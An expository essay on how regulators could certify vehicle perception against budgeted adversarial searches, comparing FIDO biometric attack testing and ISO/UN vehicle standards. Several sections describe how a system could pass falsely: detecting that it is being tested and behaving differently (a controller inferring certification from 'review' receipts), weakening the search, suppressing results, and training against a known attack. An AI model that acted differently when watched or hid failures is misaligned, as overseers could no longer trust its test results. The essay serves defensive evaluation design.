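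The 59 searches count as 59 trials, no matter how many steps each one takes. If an assessor counted 8,850 failed steps as independent trials, the limit would appear to be 0.03% instead of 5%.

A fail is harder to interpret than a pass. One success in 59 searches gives the manufacturer an artefact to study and a weakness to repair, but it doesn't show that r(B) is above 5%, since one in 59 is 1.7%. Showing that at 95% confidence would take seven successes. A regulator that needs a yes or no can refuse approval after a single success, but the correct description of one to six successes is "not demonstrated". *Limits of Statistical Assurance* likewise treats an assessment as unresolved if the budget runs out before certification.

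A pass also leaves the attacker free to choose the junction. If the search would succeed at 5% of junctions, an attacker who repeats it at ten of them has a 40% chance of finding at least one artefact that works. To keep that chance below 5%, the regulator would have to lower p to about 0.5%, which requires 585 scenarios in which the search never succeeds. The requirement therefore needs to state how many places an attacker could plausibly try, as well as how long they would spend on each.

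### Who chooses first, the attacker or the weather?

Suppose there are three patterns that might hide a stop sign, and three equally likely conditions when the car arrives.

| Pattern | Sun | Cloud | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | works | fails | fails |
| B | fails | works | fails |
| C | fails | fails | works |

An attacker who projects patterns onto the sign can look at the sky and then choose, so the attack always works. An attacker who has to print one poster beforehand succeeds a third of the time, whichever pattern is on it. Let w(a, c) be 1 if artefact a works in condition c and 0 if it does not. The two success rates are

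projector: average over c of [max over a of w(a, c)] = 1

poster: max over a of [average over c of w(a, c)] = 1/3

The poster's rate can never be higher than the projector's, because an attacker who sees the conditions can always ignore them. A test that draws a complete scenario, including the light and the car's speed, and then optimises a pattern for it measures the projector's rate, which would overstate the danger from a poster. Making the search use one pattern for all junctions would understate that danger, because a real attacker can design a poster for the junction where it will hang.

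Most physical attackers fall between these cases. An attacker with a poster knows the sign, the road layout and perhaps the model of car, and can wait for a sunny day, but doesn't know the exact speed of the next car or what will be driving in front of it. The test should let the search use everything the attacker can observe or choose before putting up the artefact. Once the search has produced a final artefact, the tester draws the remaining conditions at random.

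These draws must be new. If a search tries 150 patterns on three passes each, and every pattern works on 10% of passes, there is a 14% chance that at least one will succeed on all three by luck. The tester should therefore try the final artefact on fresh passes. An artefact that works at least 10% of the time has at least a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 29 independent passes. To allow for the 5% chance that this check misses such an artefact, the number of scenarios has to rise from 59 to 62. The check is strict on the manufacturer, because an artefact that works on only 1% of passes would still have a 25% chance of counting as a success.

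The definition of "working" can change the result completely. In the three-by-three example, each poster works a third of the time. The committed attacker's budgeted success rate is therefore zero if the requirement counts only artefacts that work on at least half of all passes, but 100% if the threshold is a quarter. On a busy road, even a poster that works on one pass in ten could cause several missed signs a day, so a low threshold is easier to justify.

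### The cost of a pass

The table shows how much simulation is needed to repeat a search as long as MITRE's (150 one-hour simulations) in every sampled scenario, at 95% confidence. It excludes the final check on fresh passes.

| Limit on r(B) | Successes allowed | Scenarios | Simulation hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 59 | 8,850 |
| 5% | 1 | 93 | 13,950 |
| 1% | 0 | 299 | 44,850 |
| 1% | 1 | 473 | 70,950 |

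One computer would need about a year for the first row and five years for the third. With a separate computer for each scenario, either test would take a little over six days. A car maker could feasibly do this in simulation, but testing on a track would be far more expensive because somebody has to print each pattern and drive past it.

Allowing one successful attack requires more scenarios but fails fewer good systems. A system with a true attack success rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 scenarios without a successful attack. If the test uses 93 scenarios and allows one success, that system's chance of passing rises to 76%, while a system with a true rate of 5% still has at most a 5% chance.

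The regulator also has to choose between long searches and many scenarios. For about the same 8,850 hours, testers could search 299 scenarios for 29 hours each. A clean result would support a limit of 1%, but only against an attacker with 29 hours. Neither result implies the other, so a regulator can't rank two products if one passed long searches in a few scenarios and the other passed short searches in many.

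### Does a larger budget always make passing harder?

If the longer search continues the shorter one, any artefact found within 150 steps has also been found within 300, so r(300) cannot be lower than r(150).

Many search programs plan around their budget, so a longer run does not simply continue a shorter one. A program given 300 steps might explore broadly for 200 before refining its best pattern, but given 150 steps it might start refining after 100. The longer run could then miss a pattern that the shorter one finds. Testers can avoid this by fixing the program's schedule in advance, running it to the largest budget of interest, and recording the effort at which it first produces a working artefact. A later pattern must not replace an earlier success. The same test then gives an estimate of r(B) for every smaller budget, and the estimates never fall as B increases. However, fixing the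 schedule rules out programs that plan well for one particular budget, and these may be the strongest.

Passing can also become easier if the regulator offsets a larger search budget by sampling fewer scenarios. Suppose doubling the search from 150 to 300 steps raises a system's attack success rate from 4% to 5%, and the regulator halves the sample from 59 to 30 to keep the total number of steps roughly constant. The system's chance of showing no successful attacks rises from 9% to 21%, although the attacker has become stronger. To avoid this, the regulator has to keep p and α fixed and let the total number of steps grow with B.

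### Passing by hindering the search

A manufacturer can lower r(B) by making its cars harder to attack or by making the search less effective. If the budget is 150 hours and a new software version takes two hours per simulation instead of one, the search gets only 75 steps. Gradient masking or removing the confidence score from the detector's output can also weaken the search, even if the same stickers still work.

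The regulator can counter this by setting the budget in steps and expert hours, and by giving testers the network's weights, its scores and permission to bypass any component that blocks the gradient. Testers can then plant failures to check whether the search still works on this product. These measures cover only the obstacles testers recognise and the kinds of failure they plant.

A car could also pass by not driving, so the regulator has to set limits on ordinary errors, such as needless braking, alongside the attack requirement. The car has to meet both with the same software and settings.

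A system can also pass because results are missing. Suppose a laboratory starts 79 searches, and in 20 of them the detector switches itself off when the picture looks odd, leaving no result. If the other 59 searches find nothing and the laboratory drops the 20, the system passes. According to *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, undefined episodes use up the nominal budget without supplying an observation, and a conclusion about the remaining episodes may not apply to all attempts if the attack affects which ones have a defined result. The strictest remedy is to count every search without a valid result as a success for the attacker. A manufacturer could then lose its approval because of a power cut, so the laboratory should be able to repeat a search if it can show that the fault was its own.

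Software may behave differently when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's diesel engines did in emissions tests, and it can do this without an explicit signal. *Limits of Statistical Assurance* includes a controller that infers whether a hidden certification has happened from receipts that read "review" with probability 0.8 during the assessment and 0.2 afterwards. Each "review" receipt multiplies the odds that the assessment is still going on by four, so three multiply them by 64. Testers can make a test harder to recognize by taking the software from a car on sale and using scenarios that resemble ordinary driving, but 150 slightly different stop signs in a row will not resemble ordinary driving.

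### Repeated attempts and familiar attacks

A system with a failure rate just above 5% has nearly a 5% chance of passing the 59-scenario test. If the manufacturer can keep resubmitting the same software with newly drawn scenarios, the chance of at least one pass reaches 22% after five attempts and about 50% after fourteen.

The regulator can prevent this by dividing α among the attempts, with 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and half the previous share for each one after that. The total then stays below 5%, however many attempts there are. With a limit of 5% on r(B), the first attempt needs 72 clean scenarios, the second 86 and the third 99. This works only if every laboratory reports every attempt to a common register, including those the manufacturer abandons halfway.

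A manufacturer that can rehearse privately with a copy of the official search program can train its detector until the program finds no successful attacks. The official result would still be statistically valid if the regulator drew new scenarios after the manufacturer had finalized its software, but it would provide little evidence about other attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this training cuts the official search's success rate from 30% to 2%, but cuts an unpublished search's rate only from 30% to 28%. The system might pass while remaining almost as vulnerable to the unpublished search as before. It could even become more vulnerable to other attacks, as the stop-sign detector trained on sticker-style examples did.

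Testers could instead run several methods in each scenario, including at least one that the manufacturer has not seen, and count the attack as successful if any of them works. Running four methods for 150 hours each would raise the search time for 59 scenarios from 8,850 to 35,400 hours. The regulator could also reserve time for an expert to adapt the attack to the product. Both changes make a pass more informative but less reproducible. A secret method won't stay secret through many tests. A manufacturer would also have grounds for complaint if it failed because its laboratory employed a better expert than its competitor's laboratory did.

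### When a better attack appears

A pass remains valid for the search that the testers used, but it can lose its practical value as soon as somebody publishes a much faster search. The certificate should therefore list the software version, the search version and the date, and it should expire.

Retesting also has limits. The laboratory can reuse its 59 scenarios against the new attack if it has kept them secret from the manufacturer; otherwise it must draw new ones. A manufacturer that releases a software update every month would need 106,200 simulation hours a year to renew the 5% claim. While the laboratory retests, cars with the published weakness remain on the road.

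### How laboratories test fingerprint readers and face recognition

Biometrics has a working precedent. In a presentation attack, someone shows a sensor a fake, such as a gelatine fingerprint or a photograph of a face. ISO's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023) (ISO/IEC 30107-3) defines how to test and report resistance to such attacks. Under the standard, evaluators rate each type of fake separately, and an error rate is defined for the most successful type within a given level of attacker effort and skill.

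ISO uses an example of two systems and ten types of fake to explain why averages are a poor guide. The first system detects every example of nine types but none of the tenth, so its average detection rate is 90%. The second detects 85% of every type. Despite its higher average, the first system is worse in a security analysis, because an attacker who discovers the tenth type can get in every time. Its worst error rate is 100%, compared with 15% for the second. The first system would be better if attackers could be prevented from using the tenth type.

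The pass marks come from the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops standards for signing in without passwords and certifies biometric products. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sets out the test. The laboratory chooses six simple types of fake, which take a layman at most a day to make, and eight harder types, which take a proficient person up to a week. It tailors half of the harder types to the product's technology. For each type, it makes a fake of each of 15 people and presents each fake ten times, for 150 presentations per type and 2,100 in total.

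The stricter level of sensor certification allows each attack type to succeed in at most 7% of its presentations, or 10 out of 150. The less strict level allows 15%, or 22 out of 150. Face recognition for checking identity documents remotely must meet the 7% limit for each type and a limit of 4% across all types, or 84 successes out of 2,100.

Like the requirement for cars, the test combines a level of effort with a fixed limit on success. It also separates random errors from attacks. The FIDO Alliance measures how often the system accepts a stranger who is not trying to deceive it, and notes that this rate gives no information about a dedicated attack.

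But the laboratory uses a small set of recipes and does not search for a new fake for each person, so the result is closer to the limits for a list of artefacts than to a budgeted attack success rate. The test also leaves out the highest level of effort, which includes silicone masks and other fakes that take experts more than a week to make.

FIDO Alliance's statistics are lenient. For false acceptances, it requires the upper end of an 80% confidence interval to be below the limit, but for fakes it uses the observed rate. Ten successes in 150 presentations are compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%, at 95% confidence, even if the presentations are independent. They probably are not, because each fake is presented ten times. FIDO Alliance argues that manufacturers aim well below the limit to avoid failing by chance.

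Published results are consistent with this. Fakes succeeded in less than 1% of 2,100 presentations to a fingerprint reader from the Taiwanese company Elan, according to Biometric Update's *Elan gets Level 2 FIDO Biometric Component Certification from Fime*. FIDO Alliance lists a rate of 1.05% for a face-recognition product from the company Aware. That rate matches 22 successes in 2,100 presentations but no whole number of successes in 150, so it seems to be an average over all types of fake. A buyer can't tell from it how often the most successful type worked, although the laboratory must include that rate in its report to the manufacturer.

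### Does the biometric test pass the coherence tests?

It handles some of them well. A manufacturer can't pass by rejecting everybody, because the same settings must reject fewer than 5% or 7% of genuine users, depending on the level. Before the test, the laboratory checks that each fake is good enough, for instance by using it to get past a system without attack detection. This serves a similar purpose to planting failures, since the laboratory would learn nothing from a fake that could never work.

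The FIDO Alliance does not count a presentation as a successful attack if the sensor fails to capture anything. If the sensor does not react to a material, the laboratory can stop after three fakes and record a success rate of 0%. That makes sense for a phone, which stays locked. But an attacker may want a moving car's detector to report nothing, so a road-vehicle test could not copy this rule.

The laboratory also sends its recipes to the manufacturer well in advance. This is fair and makes tests easier to compare, but it means that the manufacturer already knows the attacks its product will be tested against. ISO warns that error rates for one set of fakes may not apply to another. It adds that testers may get different rates with the same type of fake, and that laboratories may not reproduce each other's results. A 7% limit is therefore a convention for a particular test and doesn't mean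 that a determined attacker has a 7% chance of success.

The certification policy in FIDO Alliance (2024) uses administrative rules to deal with attacks that appear later. Certificates for remote face recognition expire after three years. If somebody finds a software vulnerability before then, the manufacturer has to submit an analysis of its effects, and the Alliance can demand a new test. The Alliance can also suspend a certificate, and it revokes one that stays suspended for more than 180 days. New versions of the requirements normally replace old ones after six months, or immediately if a threat is widespread. After a major software change, a laboratory may reuse the data from a sensor's earlier test only if the manufacturer never received those data.

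The requirements have changed since 2018, when a draft allowed most types of fake to succeed in up to 20% of presentations and any single type in up to half. The 7% limit was introduced in 2020, and tests with deepfake videos were added in 2023. Injection attacks, which bypass the camera and feed a false video into the system, still have no numerical limit. FIDO Alliance asks manufacturers to document their protection against these attacks, and the laboratory checks the documents. Other certifiers are also extending their criteria. In July 2026, Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reported that the Kantara Initiative had added detection of injection attacks, following new guidelines from the US standards institute NIST.

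### What the vehicle and AI standards ask for

The main standards for vehicle security and AI robustness take a different approach. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard on cybersecurity for road vehicles, manufacturers analyse threats and assess their risks. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) applies this analysis to vehicle perception. It lists what needs protection, describes possible attacks, rates the impact and feasibility of each as high, medium or low, and combines the ratings into a risk level.

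One of their scenarios is a sticker on a vehicle that makes a network detect an empty road. They rate its impact as high because it could cause a crash, and its feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle. The resulting risk is high, and they recommend adversarial training and work on physical robustness. The procedure doesn't require measuring how often a search finds such a sticker, before or after the improvements. A detector that a sticker fools at half of all junctions could get the same ratings as one that it fools at one in a hundred.

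UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new vehicle types in the countries that apply it, including EU members. Its original text, in force since January 2021, requires a manufacturer to have a certified cybersecurity management system, assess and reduce the risks to each vehicle type, and carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing" of its security measures before approval. The manufacturer and the approval authority decide what is sufficient, and the text sets no maximum success rate for attacks on perception.

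ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. Pavlitska and colleagues consider it the most comprehensive guidance on machine-learning risks among the documents they compare, and mention its recommendations on redundancy, robustness testing and varied training data. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 is an overview, and Part 2 covers formal methods, which prove statements about a network's output for a set of inputs. These documents help a manufacturer choose and carry out a test, but the manufacturer or its customer must decide what result is acceptable.

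Pavlitska and colleagues report no numerical limit on attack success in any of the ISO documents. They conclude that the existing standards do not fully cover the weaknesses of neural networks. Their comparison omits Regulation 155 and covers editions only up to 2024, so it doesn't rule out a limit added by a later amendment.

A manufacturer can use the combined requirement without waiting for a new standard. ISO/SAE 21434 already lets manufacturers base an attack's feasibility rating on factors such as the time, expertise and equipment it takes, much like the levels of effort in the biometric test. A record of 59 searches, each with 150 steps and a stated level of access, would be better evidence for that rating than the observation that an attacker has to walk up to the car.
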